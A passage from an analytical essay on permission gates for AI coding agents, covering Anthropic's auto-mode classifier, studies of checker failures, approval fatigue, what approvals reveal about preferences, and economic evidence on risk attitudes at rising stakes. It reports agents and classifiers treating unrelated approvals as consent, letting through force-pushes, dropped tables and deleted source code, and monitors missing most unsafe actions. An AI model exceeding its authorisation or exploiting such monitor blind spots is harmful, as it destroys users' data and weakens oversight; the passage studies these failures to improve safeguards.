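In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but treated something the user had said or approved as consent to an action it didn't cover. In one case, it accepted a request to clean up a proposed code change as consent to a force-push, which the user had not mentioned. In others, it relied on the user's earlier approval of a similar action. An independent check is supposed to avoid extending old approvals too far, but it can make the same mistake within a single session.

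*Same Operation, Different Permission* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested how well checkers recognise authorisation. The tests kept each action the same and changed only the evidence about whether it was permitted, for example by having the person who granted permission later withdraw it. Two of the eight checkers were right in all 160 test cases, while another, Nemotron, allowed 58 of the 80 forbidden actions. Some current models can therefore do this task, but performance depends heavily on the checker.

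Adding a second checker can prevent wrong approvals, but it can also block many valid requests. On another 1,215 requests, taken from public examples of access policies, Qwen3.5-27B wrongly approved one and wrongly refused ten. When Jing and colleagues required a second model to agree, this blocked the wrong approval but also led to 171 valid requests being refused. Preventing one error might justify 171 refusals if that error would destroy a company's database, but not if it would let someone view a harmless folder.

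### Consequences that the checker can't see

A low average miss rate is not very reassuring if the misses are concentrated in unfamiliar, high-stakes situations. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode soon after its launch on 128 requests where the goal was clear but the target, the scope or the risk was not. Auto mode let through 81% of the unsafe actions. More than a third of the actions that changed something never reached the classifier, because they were edits to project files. Among the actions the classifier evaluated, it missed 70.3% of the unsafe ones and blocked 31.9% of the safe ones.

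The researchers chose these requests to be difficult, and they say their result doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17%, which comes from a different mix of cases. Anthropic has also changed the system since then. But the result shows that a miss rate measured on one set of tasks can greatly understate the rate on another, and a rare, high-stakes action is likely to differ from the cases developers tested.

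Some dangers don't appear in the command itself. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a command meant to clear out old build files. In one project it deletes only those files, and in another it deletes the source code and its history, depending on instructions stored in a separate file. A classifier given only the command can't distinguish the two cases.

One proposed solution, Caper, runs each command in an isolated copy of the project and gives the checker a short report of what changed. If the checker rejects the command, Caper restores the earlier state. In one test, auto mode allowed a requested database update that also dropped three tables. Caper's report showed that the database had shrunk from 32 to 20 kilobytes, so the checker blocked the command. The agent then made a backup and ran only the part of the update that the user wanted.

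Wu, Chen and colleagues ran 102 tasks in which an ordinary-looking command destroyed a file. Under auto mode, 62.7% of the tasks ended in harm, compared with 6.9% when Caper replaced auto mode's classifier. They used an OpenAI model as the classifier in both cases, so the 62.7% figure doesn't measure the version of auto mode that Anthropic's customers normally use. The comparison still supports judging actions by their effects.

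A trial run on a copy also makes some irreversible actions reversible, since the agent can delete the archive there without touching the original. This doesn't work for actions with effects outside the copy, such as sending an email or a payment. Nobody can take those back, so the system has to block them during the trial and judge the attempt.

### How this differs from a separate rule

Auto mode's default blocks resemble the "or" rule because they apply regardless of the agent's confidence or its estimate of L. But auto mode uses more context. For example, it lets an agent delete a thumbnail the agent has just created, but gives more protection to one that existed before the session. It should also accept a direct order to delete the archive without asking again.

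The view is even closer to Tang and colleagues' permission requirement, but auto mode's classifier must infer consent from a conversation instead of reading it from a ledger. The never-approve category is stricter and resembles the top level of a ranked utility.

Anthropic's default rules replace the agent's guess about L with general judgements about which kinds of action are serious. They don't distinguish an archive that holds a company's only records from one that nobody needs, unless the user has identified the important one. A fixed rule has the same limitation, but it applies every time the software recognises the action, while a classifier's results may vary from case to case. Claude Code users can combine the two, with "deny" or "ask" rules for the few things they must not lose and the classifier for most other risky actions.

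## What a routine approval reveals about what the user wants

Anthropic built auto mode partly in response to approval fatigue, where users approve requests without checking them carefully. This lets some bad actions through. If the agent also learns from the users' answers, it can get the wrong idea of what they want and apply it to later actions.

Approvals can mislead an agent even when the user reads every prompt. The record may contain nothing like the action the agent is considering, and the user can't fill that gap by reading more closely. Users with very different preferences may also have given exactly the same answers, and the agent couldn't tell from a longer record why the user said yes.

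### Approving without reading

In August 2026, Anthropic published a study of 1,053 professional testers hired through a research vendor. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did no harm because only the displayed text had changed.

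Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command. About 17% refused when it came early in a session, and about 5% when it came after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands, which suggests that anyone who looked could have recognised the danger.

The study has several weaknesses. The testers had none of their own files at stake, so some may have approved the command because they didn't care what happened to a test environment. People paid to complete a session may also care more about finishing it than about protecting that environment. As with the production sessions, Anthropic was evaluating its own product, and it doesn't report whether the dangerous prompt appeared at a random point. If the point wasn't random, the testers who had answered 50 prompts may have been clicking through quickly from the start. On the other hand, people who know they are being evaluated are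 usually more careful.

Real use shows a similar pattern. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents, so they do disagree with the agent when it describes its intentions in ordinary language. But a plan gives them more to disagree with than a command to run the tests, and rejecting a plan is a normal way to revise it. A user who has corrected the plan also has less reason to refuse the steps that follow.

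A rising approval rate is hard to interpret for the same reason. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) found that when people reviewed code written by AI agents, approvals rose while reviewers wrote 28% fewer comments. Reviewers might have learned that the agent deserved more trust, been overloaded, or stopped looking closely. *Habituation at the Gate* favours the last explanation because the reviewers whose approvals rose most also tended to reduce their comments most. It can't rule out earned trust, since better code needs fewer comments.

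### How much one approval should change the agent's mind

Bayes' rule shows how much an agent should learn from an approval. Suppose a certain kind of action has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being dangerous. If users approve safe requests 97% of the time and dangerous ones 86.4% of the time, the chance of danger after one approval is

(0.001 × 0.864) / (0.001 × 0.864 + 0.999 × 0.97) ≈ 0.00089,

or about 0.89 in 1,000. The approval has told the agent almost nothing.

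The calculation is only illustrative, because the 97% comes from people doing their own work and the 86.4% comes from the paid testers. If the testers approved only 90% of safe requests, one approval would leave the chance of danger at 0.96 in 1,000.

Yan's experiment measured both rates in the same people. Participants who decided on every action approved 94.1% of the actions their task required and 40.3% of the overreach. They also distinguished between kinds of overreach, with 88% letting the assistant phone the airport but only 21% letting it post publicly that they were travelling. They answered 18 plain-language prompts, so they had little time to tire.

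The table compares the two sources. For Yan's participants, "safe" means required by the task and "dangerous" means overreach, which was often much milder than a dangerous command.

| Answer | Chance of this answer if safe | Chance if dangerous | Chance of danger afterwards, starting from 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval, all testers | 97% | 86.4% | 0.89 in 1,000 |
| Approval, testers after 50 prompts | 97% | 95% | 0.98 in 1,000 |
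| Approval, Yan's participants | 94.1% | 40.3% | 0.43 in 1,000 |
| Refusal, all testers | 3% | 13.6% | 4.5 in 1,000 |
| Refusal, Yan's participants | 5.9% | 59.7% | 10 in 1,000 |

Approvals are therefore some evidence of what the user wants, but how much depends heavily on how closely people read what they approve. Refusals are much more informative. By the testers' figures, it would take about 13 approvals to cancel out one refusal, even if every approval were independent evidence.

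One user's approvals of the same kind of action probably aren't independent of each other. An agent that treated 20 of them as independent would conclude that they had cut the chance of danger from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 10,000. But the same person gave all 20 answers, and someone who didn't read the last prompt may well not have read the others.

In an extreme case, 86.4% of users approve everything unread, while the rest read everything and refuse every dangerous request and 22% of safe ones. The overall approval rates are the same, at 97% for safe requests and 86.4% for dangerous ones. Yet 20 approvals in a row now leave the chance of danger at almost exactly 1 in 1,000. A user who read the prompts would almost certainly have refused something by then, so the 20 approvals mainly show that this user doesn't read them.

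Real users fall somewhere between these extremes, and their attention varies within a session. The agent may also have better evidence than the approvals. If the 20 actions ran and did no harm, that is evidence that such actions are safe, and it is equally strong whether or not anyone approved them.

### Reading is not always enough

A user can study a prompt and still not know what they are approving. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* analyses 290 public reports of agents misusing their access to files. In 105 of them, the user's review, or lack of it, contributed to the misuse. In 80 cases the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt did not make the action's effects clear, for example because it named a setup script but did not show the code inside. An approval is evidence about the action as the user understood it, which may not be the action the agent took.

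Users can miss errors even when they check an agent's work. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of 36 people overseeing agents, participants ran tests and inspected the output but didn't produce the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. They were about equally confident on every task, although the share of defects they found varied widely. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) also found that people missed small but important errors when they reviewed a detailed list of an agent's steps. Even if a user spent time on an approval or felt sure of it, an agent can't assume that the approval is reliable.

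### Actions missing from the record

If the user reads and understands every prompt and has approved 300 actions without a refusal, the agent can be 95% confident that the user would refuse no more than about 1% of such actions. This assumes that each action is an independent draw from the same mix. If the true refusal rate is r, the chance of 300 approvals in a row is (1 − r)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when r is about 3/300, or 1%. Statisticians call this the rule of three, because after n cases without an event, the 95% upper limit on its rate is about 3/n.

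A refusal rate below 1% is an average over all actions, so it doesn't show how a user would respond to a rare kind. Suppose one action in 10,000 would destroy something irreplaceable. A record of 300 actions has a 97% chance of containing none of these, and in that case a user who would refuse every one would have the same record as a user who would approve every one. The 1% limit can't distinguish these users either, because refusing every such action would add only 0.01 percentage points to the refusal rate.

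The agent would need about 30,000 actions to be 95% sure of encountering one case, which is about eight years at ten prompts a day. If the user caught dangerous requests only as often as the testers did, the agent would need about 220,000 actions, or 60 years, for the same chance of seeing one refusal. Both figures assume that future work resembles past work, but the mix of actions changes as soon as a user first gives the agent access to a production database.

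Irreversible actions as a whole are more common than this. For Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Claude classified a sample of 998,481 steps that agents took through Anthropic's public API and judged 0.8% of them irreversible (sending an email to a customer, for example). At that rate, 300 actions would include two or three irreversible ones on average, with a 9% chance of including none.

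An approval record will therefore usually contain some irreversible actions, but mostly ones like emails to customers. It will lack actions that are both irreversible and very harmful if wrong. An agent that groups all irreversible actions together might learn from the record that the user is relaxed about irreversibility. The 0.8% figure is an estimate. Claude saw each step with its surrounding context, but it couldn't tell real deployments from tests. The sample covers only one company's models, and nearly half of it is software engineering.

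### Users who stop answering prompts

Users also create gaps in the record when they turn on automatic approval. The same study found that people with fewer than 50 sessions of Claude Code used full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while people with about 750 sessions used it in over 40%. Fully auto-approved sessions contain no individual approvals to learn from, so the most experienced users may leave the fewest approvals for the time they spend.

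Standing permissions can also inflate the record of approvals. By June 2026, according to Anthropic, 62% of Claude Code users had used the mode that skips permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. If the software logs each action under a standing rule as another approval, the agent will count thousands of decisions that nobody made. A designer could avoid this by recording the rule as a single choice and marking the actions taken under it as unreviewed.

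Users who turn on automatic approval can still oversee the agent. New users interrupted Claude in about 5% of turns, while experienced users did so in about 9%. Anthropic suggests that people shift from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong, though experienced users may also have harder tasks that need more correction. Interruptions partly replace the evidence about preferences that answers to approval prompts would have given. They are little help with an irreversible action, because the user may interrupt only after it has run.

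### Identical records from different users

Now suppose that the record has no gaps and the agent knows exactly what the user would answer to every possible prompt. It still might not know what the user wants. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person with two parts. A reward function, R, says how good each action is for the person in each situation, so it plays the role of utility. A planner, p, turns those preferences into behaviour, and includes all the person's habits, biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour, π:

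π = p(R).

"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) proves that for any behaviour π and any reward function R, there is a planner p, a mapping from reward functions to behaviour, that produces π from R. One such planner produces π whatever the reward function is. Without an assumption about how people turn preferences into behaviour, any behaviour is therefore compatible with any preferences.

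The obvious response is to choose the simplest explanation, as scientists often do. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the pair p and R. By this measure, three absurd explanations are among the simplest:

- The person wants nothing and would behave this way regardless.
- The person wants to do exactly what they do, and never makes a mistake.
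- The person wants the opposite of everything they do, and always fails to get it.

A realistic explanation takes longer to describe because it has to specify human biases in detail. Reversing both its preferences and its planner gives another explanation that produces the same behaviour and is about equally simple, so simplicity can't even establish whether the person likes or dislikes an outcome. This part of the argument is less rigorous than the theorem, since the length of a program depends on the programming language, and Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture that realistic explanations are complex.

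A user may approve every deletion because they don't read the prompts or because they don't mind losing the files. Suppose two users have each approved 500 deletions, including three of files with no backup. One was tired and read none of the prompts, and would consider losing an important file as bad as 100,000 interruptions. The other was indifferent and read them all, and would consider it as bad as two. The agent is now about to delete another file with no backup, and there is a 1% chance that the file is important. The expected loss from deleting it is 1,000 interruptions for the tired user and 0.02 for the indifferent one. Asking takes one interruption, so the agent should ask the tired user but delete the file without asking the indifferent one. However, it can't tell from the approval records which user it has.

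Ou's system would treat both users as tolerant of risk, because it models each approval as a deliberate comparison plus some random noise. Only the indifferent user is tolerant of risk, and the mistake about the tired user is dangerous.

### The assumptions an agent needs

The theorem still leaves room for learning from approvals. People judge one another's preferences all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that they must share normative assumptions, or beliefs about what people tend to want and what counts as sensible behaviour. Few users would dispute, for example, that people rarely want to lose the only copy of their work. A designer can build that assumption into the agent's prior, and at high stakes the prior may matter more than the approval record.

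An agent with a wrong model of how a person behaves can draw wrong conclusions about their preferences. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) works out how much ambiguity remains under the standard models of behaviour, and how far a real person can depart from each model before the inferences fail. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) discusses a more forgiving assumption, that people make sensible use of limited time and attention. An agent that accepted this would expect some mistakes and give more weight to decisions the user had considered for longer.

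*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) proposes changing how much an AI system trusts each answer. In the usual model of noisy choice, applied to approvals, the chance that a user approves is

1 / (1 + e^(−βr)),

where r is how much better approving is for the user than refusing, and β measures how consistently the user picks the better option. Most systems use one fixed β. The paper lowers it in contexts where bias is likely to distort people's judgement. An agent could do the same late in a long session.

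That would help, but it describes approval fatigue poorly. As β approaches zero, the model predicts that the user will approve half the time, whereas testers who had seen 50 prompts approved the dangerous command about 95% of the time. They leaned towards yes. The paper is concerned with choices between two outputs, where there is no such default answer. For approvals, a better formula might be

a / (1 + e^(−βr)) + (1 − a),

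where a is the chance that the user reads the prompt, and a user who doesn't read it approves. When a is close to zero, an approval carries almost no information about r. The difficulty is that a long run of approvals can mean either that a is low or that r is high, so the agent needs some other evidence of whether the user was reading.

### What other behaviour can add

The best reply to this is that a system can learn from more than approvals. It can also record when users refuse, rewrite instructions, reject plans or interrupt, and how long they take to answer. The tired user and the indifferent user might give identical approvals but differ in all these other behaviors.

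Users' objections to an agent's work provide plenty of behaviour to learn from. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 coding sessions from developers who agreed to share them. In the Claude Code sessions, users interrupted the agent or pushed back on its work after 50.2% of their prompts, but refused only 3% of permission requests. The two rates count different things, but they show that people who almost never refuse permission still object to the agent's work very often.

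Corrections can also give a reason, which a click can't. An agent learns more from "Don't commit before I've looked at it" than from a refused commit. But most corrections concern the quality of the work, and a user who is demanding about code may be careless about backups. Some of these signals are as ambiguous as approvals. In sessions where the agent wrote nearly all the code, users kept 65.0% of what it produced, compared with 55.9% when they shared the writing with it. Baumann and colleagues point out that either the agent's work better suited what users wanted or they examined it less closely.

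Interruptions are also ambiguous, and a system that treated every one as an objection would misread many of them. In Anthropic's sample of 500,000 interruptions, about 32% supplied missing technical context or a correction. Another 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 14% because the user had received enough help or wanted to take the next step themselves.

Kim, Wu and Kim (2026), in *SWE-WhatIf*, tested whether corrections provide information about situations outside the record. From each of 89 recorded sessions, they built a simulated user with the real user's goals, standards and reasons for raising each request. The simulated user then worked with two new agents, one told to repeat the actions the real user had objected to and the other told to avoid them. If the simulation had captured the user's reasons, it should get better results with the agent that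 avoided those actions.

The researchers scored each replay by the share of goals the agent met, adjusted for how many messages the simulated user had to send. The agent that avoided the unwanted actions did better in 52 tasks and worse in 23, with an overall win rate of 66.3%. The three other simulators had win rates between 51% and 56%, which were not reliably above chance. Recorded corrections can therefore help predict reactions when an agent takes a different path. But the test reused objections the user had already made, and a language model judged the results. The researchers also didn't test whether someone who complains about early commits would object to deleting a database.

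### Fast answers and slow answers

People often decide faster when their preference is stronger, as Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues note in *ResponseRank* (2025), so response times can help show how strong a preference is, which yes-or-no answers alone may not. Software can also record response times without asking the user anything.

*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (Sun, Xu and Wei, 2026) studies a simple one-layer transformer, the type of network behind language models, that has to infer a new person's preferences from examples. The paper proves that even with unlimited examples, the network makes errors for some people if it sees only their choices, but can recover the preferences correctly if it also sees response times. The errors come partly from how this network summarises the choices. A method that fitted the choice model directly could recover the strength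 of each preference from enough noisy answers if it knew how noisy the person's answers were, but it wouldn't know this for a tired user.

*Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) combines choices with response times in a way that keeps small errors in the response-time model from biasing the result. Kaufmann and colleagues more cautiously compare times only within groups of similar responses, such as those from the same person, because people read at different speeds and some questions are harder. In simulations, their method needed only 61% to 83% as much data to match a method that used choices alone. The simulated response times followed the strength of preference by design, so these results don't show that times from real permission prompts would do the same.

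Permission prompts are a problem for this approach because a half-second approval could mean that the user strongly wants the action or that they didn't read the prompt. Methods based on response time treat a quick answer as a sign of a strong preference, whereas the proposal to favour longer deliberation treats it as weak evidence. When the stakes are high, the agent has to decide which interpretation is right. One reasonable rule is to discount any approval that arrives faster than a person could read the command. Slow answers are harder to interpret, because the user may have been considering the request or doing something else. *Habituation at the Gate* reports that reviewers took longer to respond even as they seemed to review less, and attributes the delay mostly to longer queues.

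### Data that would test the reply

To test whether this extra behaviour solves the problem, researchers would need to follow the same users for months and record what each prompt showed, what the action did, how long the user took and what they corrected. They would also need to measure attention, which they could do by planting prompts at random that describe a dangerous action but do no harm. One planted prompt a week would give 52 a year, enough to distinguish a user who catches 80% of dangers from one who catches 20%. Planted prompts might make people more careful, so the researchers would need a comparison group that saw few of them.

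Researchers would then need to test the records against something other than more clicks. They could go back to users when they were rested and away from the task, show them what certain actions would do, and ask whether they would want those actions and how bad a mistake would be. In Yan's experiment, among people who approved each action, outcomes matched the preferences they had stated beforehand 75.2% of the time.

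For a decisive test, researchers would train one system on approvals alone and another on the full record, using only routine, reversible actions. Both systems would then predict users' considered answers about severe, irreversible actions, because better predictions about the next routine command would not be enough. If the system trained on the full record correctly predicted that the tired user would take back an approval and the indifferent user would stand by it, the reply would be right about the cases that matter most.

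Even this test relies on the normative assumption that the rested answer is closer to what the user really wants. Armstrong and Mindermann note that people's judgements of their own values change with details as small as the order of the questions. Few users would dispute the assumption when they gave the hurried answer by clicking without reading, but it is less secure when they gave both answers carefully and the answers still differ.

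## Whether attitudes to risk and loss stay the same as stakes rise

If a user reads and understands every prompt and answers carefully, the agent learns a lot about which small risks they will take. To decide whether they would accept a large risk, it also has to assume something about how their attitude changes as the stakes rise, and a record of small decisions contains no evidence about that.

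Economists have studied the step from small stakes to large ones with gambles for money, where they can set the odds and the stakes exactly. Many people are risk averse, meaning they prefer a sure outcome to a gamble with the same or a higher average payoff. The standard explanation is that each extra dollar adds less utility than the one before, so the curve of utility against wealth is concave. The dollars someone might lose in an even bet are then worth more to them than the dollars they might win. If one curve described a person at all stakes, an agent could fit it to their choices at small stakes and use it to predict their choices at large ones.

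### What small refusals imply on a single curve

Matthew Rabin's *Risk Aversion and Expected-Utility Theory* (2000) proves that this method gives absurd results. In one example, a person turns down a 50–50 bet to lose $100 or gain $110 whenever their wealth is between $100 and $300,000. If they maximise expected utility with a concave utility curve, then at a wealth of $290,000 they must also turn down a 50–50 bet to lose $2,000 or gain $12 million.

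The proof starts from a single refusal. If u(w) is the utility of wealth w, refusing the small bet means that

u(w + 110) − u(w) < u(w) − u(w − 100).

The next $110 is worth less to the person than the last $100, so on average a dollar just above wealth w is worth less than 10/11 of a dollar just below it. The person also refuses the bet at wealth w + 110, so the same argument applies there. The value of an extra dollar therefore falls by at least 9% with every $110 of extra wealth.

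If the person starts with $290,000 and the value of their last $100 is one unit, the first $110 of winnings adds less than one unit, the next $110 less than 10/11 of a unit, and the next less than (10/11)². This series never adds up to more than 11 units. After 90 steps the person has about $300,000, and Rabin assumes only that the curve doesn't get steeper above that point. By then an extra dollar is worth less than two millionths of a unit, so another $12 million adds at most about 21 units, and the entire prize is worth less than 32.

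As the person's wealth falls from $290,000, the value of a dollar rises by at least 10% with every $110 lost. Losing $2,000 therefore takes away more than 50 units of value, so the person has to refuse the bet.

### Too much caution or none

An agent that fitted such a curve to a cautious user would predict that the user would refuse almost any large risk, however good the odds. An agent that assumed a straight line would make the opposite mistake. It would predict that people accept every bet with a positive average payoff, so someone with $290,000 would accept a 50–50 bet to lose $200,000 or gain $220,000.

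The table also includes a logarithmic curve, on which a given percentage change in wealth matters equally at every level of wealth. The last column shows how much the choice of curve affects L, the loss from a mistake.

| Curve, for someone with $290,000 | Lose $100 or gain $110 | Lose $200,000 or gain $220,000 | Number of $100 losses as bad as losing $200,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | Accept | Accept | 2,000 |
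| Logarithmic | Accept | Refuse | About 3,400 |
| Concave, with the small bet refused at every wealth from $100 to $300,000 | Refuse | Refuse | More than 10⁷⁶ |

Small choices can't show whether a person's preferences follow the straight line or the logarithmic curve. The small bet is equivalent to a sure $5.00 on the line and $4.98 on the curve, and no realistic number of approvals would reveal a two-cent difference. But the large bet is equivalent to a sure gain of $10,000 on the line and a sure loss of about $76,000 on the curve.

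With the curve in the last row, the escalation threshold would be so close to 1 that no evidence could meet it. The agent would ask about any action with the slightest chance of losing $200,000, which includes most of what it does on a computer that holds a business's accounts.

### Utility of gains and losses instead of wealth

Cox and Sadiraj (2001), in *Risk Aversion and Expected Utility Theory*, reply that Rabin's result depends on defining utility over total wealth. His proof combines refusals of a small bet at different wealth levels, each of which constrains a different part of the utility curve. If people instead assign utility to the amount they gain or lose, every refusal constrains the same part of the curve, around zero, so the refusals can't be combined to infer how people would treat larger bets.

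One possible utility function follows a square-root curve for gains or losses of up to $100 and continues in straight lines beyond that. Someone with this utility function refuses to risk $100 to gain $110 at any level of wealth, but would risk $2,000 to gain $3,500, which is not an absurd choice.

Cox and Sadiraj's reply preserves expected utility but doesn't help an agent that has seen only small choices. Small choices don't constrain the utility function beyond $100, so Cox and Sadiraj could draw straight lines there, but they could equally have drawn another shape. Someone who wants an agent to use one set of preferences at all stakes can accept this, but must get the large-stakes part of the function from something other than small approvals.

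Replacing expected utility with another theory doesn't solve the problem either. Safra and Segal (2008) show in *Calibration Results for Non‐Expected Utility Theories* that arguments like Rabin's apply to general alternatives too. According to Harrison, Lau and colleagues (2017) in *Small Stakes Risk Aversion in the Laboratory*, these arguments all rest on the assumption that people evaluate their total wealth.

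There is good evidence that people's attitudes to risk change as stakes rise. In *Risk Aversion and Expected-Utility Theory*, Schechter (2006) gave 188 people in rural Paraguay two-thirds of a day's wages and let them bet any part of it on a favourable roll of a die. From their bets she calculated a coefficient of relative risk aversion, which is 0 if utility rises in a straight line with wealth and 1 if it follows a logarithmic curve. Assuming the players had to spend their winnings that day, the average coefficient was at least 1.92. Assuming they could save, it was at least 2,428, and someone that cautious would give up 0.97% of their wealth to avoid an even chance of gaining or losing 1% of it.

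The players could save, so Schechter concludes that they judged the bet separately from the rest of their finances. One farmer said he planned to get drunk on his winnings, because his wife had no claim on money that didn't come from his salary.

Harrison, Lau and colleagues tested the premise of Rabin's example, that people are cautious at every level of wealth. They gave 590 students 28 choices between a sure sum and a gamble with a slightly higher average payoff. The estimated chance of choosing the sure sum was 68% when it was $15 and 33% when it was $135, so these students did not fit the premise. Because an extra $120 barely changes anyone's total wealth, they may have compared the possible gain and loss with the sure sum rather than with their wealth.

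Permission prompts probably encourage the same habit, since each one shows a single command. A user might accept a 1 in 1,000 risk of losing a folder each time, without noticing that 1,000 such approvals give a 63% chance of losing it. The agent would be wrong to infer from those approvals that the user accepts a 63% chance.

### Raising real payoffs up to 90 times

Holt and Laury (2002), in *Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects*, measured how caution changes when the payoffs of the same gamble are scaled up. Participants made ten choices between a safer lottery that paid $2.00 or $1.60 and a riskier one that paid $3.85 or $0.10. In both lotteries, the chance of the higher payoff rose in equal steps from 10% in the first choice to 100% in the tenth. Someone who cared only about average payoffs would choose the safer lottery four times and then switch, so more than four safe choices indicate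 risk aversion.

Participants then repeated the choices with every payoff multiplied by 20, 50 or 90, sometimes for imagined money and sometimes for cash. At 90 times the original payoffs, the safer lottery paid either $180 or $144, and the riskier one paid either $346.50 or $9.

As the payoffs rose, people became much more cautious when the money was real but hardly more cautious when it was imagined. In the version with the largest payoffs, six of the 18 people avoided any chance of the $9 payoff. Of the 93 people who made both real and imagined choices at 20 times the original payoffs, 44 were more cautious with real money and seven were less cautious.

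Harrison, Johnson and colleagues (2005), in *Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects*, pointed out a flaw in the design. Everyone had made the small-payoff choices before the large-payoff ones, so practice could have caused some of the change. In their own experiment, which multiplied payoffs by ten, the coefficient of relative risk aversion was 0.37 for small payoffs. For large payoffs, it was 0.74 among people who had made the small-payoff choices first and 0.57 among people who saw only the large payoffs. The size of the payoffs therefore accounted for a little over half of the apparent increase.

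Holt and Laury repeated the experiment in *Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects: New Data without Order Effects* (2005), using separate groups so that each person saw only one version. People still made more safe choices as the stakes rose when the money was real. The table shows the average number of safe choices in both experiments.

| Payoffs | Real money, 2002 | Imagined money, 2002 | Real money, separate groups | Imagined money, separate groups |
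|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5.2 | Not tested | 5.7 | 5.6 |
| 20 times | 6.0 | 4.9 | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| 50 times | 6.8 | 5.1 | Not tested | Not tested |
| 90 times | 7.2 | 5.3 | Not tested | Not tested |

The 2002 results also show that standard curves extrapolate badly, even over this modest range. If relative risk aversion were constant, people would make the same number of safe choices at every scale, because the multiplier cancels out. Another common curve keeps absolute risk aversion constant, so a gamble of a given dollar size always feels equally risky. When Holt and Laury fitted that curve to the low-stakes choices, it predicted nine safe choices at 20 times the payoffs, but people made six.

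A more flexible function matched the averages at all four scales well, but Holt and Laury had fitted it to data from all four. It also gives implausible results at much higher stakes, where it implies that people would prefer a sure $51,000 to an even chance of $50,000 or $100,000. Data on stakes up to hundreds of dollars therefore don't determine how people choose when tens of thousands are at stake.

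For an agent, the more worrying error is to assume that a user's caution stays constant as stakes rise. A user who seems only slightly cautious about small actions is likely to be more cautious about large ones, so an agent that assumes the same level of caution for both will take risks the user would refuse.

### The Allais paradox at high stakes

Perhaps no utility curve would work, because people may not maximise expected utility when stakes are high. In 1953 the economist Maurice Allais described two decisions that test whether they do. X is a sum of money.

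- In the first, people choose between X for certain and a gamble with an 89% chance of X, a 10% chance of five times X and a 1% chance of nothing.
- In the second, they choose between an 11% chance of X and a 10% chance of five times X.

In both decisions, the expected utility of the safer option minus that of the riskier one is

0.11u(X) − 0.10u(5X) − 0.01u(0).

Someone who maximises expected utility must therefore choose the safer option both times or the riskier option both times, whatever their utility function. But many people take the certain X in the first decision and the riskier gamble in the second.

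Economists have often argued that people would stop making such inconsistent choices if enough money were at stake. *How Real is Hypothetical?* (Gneezy, Halevy and colleagues, 2024) tested this on 955 students in Nairobi. X was either 100 Kenyan shillings (about 80 US cents) or 10,000 shillings. The top prize in the large version was about $400, or four to five months' income for a typical participant. People playing for real money made only one of the two decisions, so the researchers compared choices between groups.

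| Stakes | Safer option when it was certain | Safer option when it was an 11% chance | Difference, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, real | 14.8% | 5.1% | 10 |
| Small, imagined | 27.5% | 10.6% | 17 |
| Large, real | 56.0% | 31.8% | 24 |
| Large, imagined | 47.8% | 17.0% | 31 |

Expected utility theory predicts no difference between the two decisions. With real money, the difference more than doubled as the stakes rose, so people's choices moved further from the theory. Carelessness doesn't explain this, because random errors pull choices towards 50%, and Gneezy and colleagues point out that removing them would make the difference at high stakes even larger. Participants also took longer over large real decisions, with a median of 137 seconds instead of 118.

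Many people will give up a lot to remove a 1% chance of ending up with nothing, and they do so more often when the sum matters to them. An agent that calculates correctly with a utility function fitted to small choices might therefore accept a 1% chance of losing an archive when the user would not.

Someone who calls such a refusal a mistake, and says the agent serves the user better by maximising expected utility, is making a defensible claim about what is good for the user rather than about their learned preferences. A record of small approvals is also not enough to justify imposing that view on an irreversible decision.

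### Imagined large choices and real small ones

Nobody can ask a user to risk a real database just to learn their preferences, so an agent has to rely on either the user's real low-stakes decisions or their answers to questions about hypothetical high-stakes ones.

In Nairobi, imagined large-stakes choices predicted real large-stakes choices better than real small-stakes choices did. When the safer option was certain, imagined large stakes underestimated the share of people who chose it by 8 percentage points, and real small stakes underestimated it by 41. In the other decision, the errors were 15 and 27 points, respectively. The imagined choices also came closer to matching the inconsistency between the two decisions, but this evidence is weaker because the two errors were not reliably different in size.

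Holt and Laury's results give less reason to rely on imagined choices, since multiplying imagined payoffs had almost no effect. The sums in Nairobi were much larger relative to participants' incomes, which may have made them easier to take seriously. In both studies, people underestimated how cautious they would be when a lot of real money was at stake.

This supports asking users in advance about serious cases, and suggests how to interpret their answers. If someone says during setup that the agent must never delete an archive, they probably mean it at least as strongly when the archive is actually in danger. The agent has less reason to trust permission to delete it.

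At small stakes, people in Nairobi made the opposite mistake and imagined they would be more cautious than they were. Participants in Yan's experiment also often approved small actions of a kind they had earlier said the assistant should never take, although they had nothing to lose in either case. A designer who checked users' stated limits against their behaviour only on minor actions might wrongly conclude that people always overstate how strict their limits are.

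### Small losses and large losses

Loss aversion means giving a loss more weight than a gain of the same size. Researchers measure it with a coefficient, λ. If λ is 2, losing $10 is as bad as gaining $20 is good. *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion* combines 607 estimates from 150 articles and puts the average at 1.955, but this average can hide differences between small and large losses.

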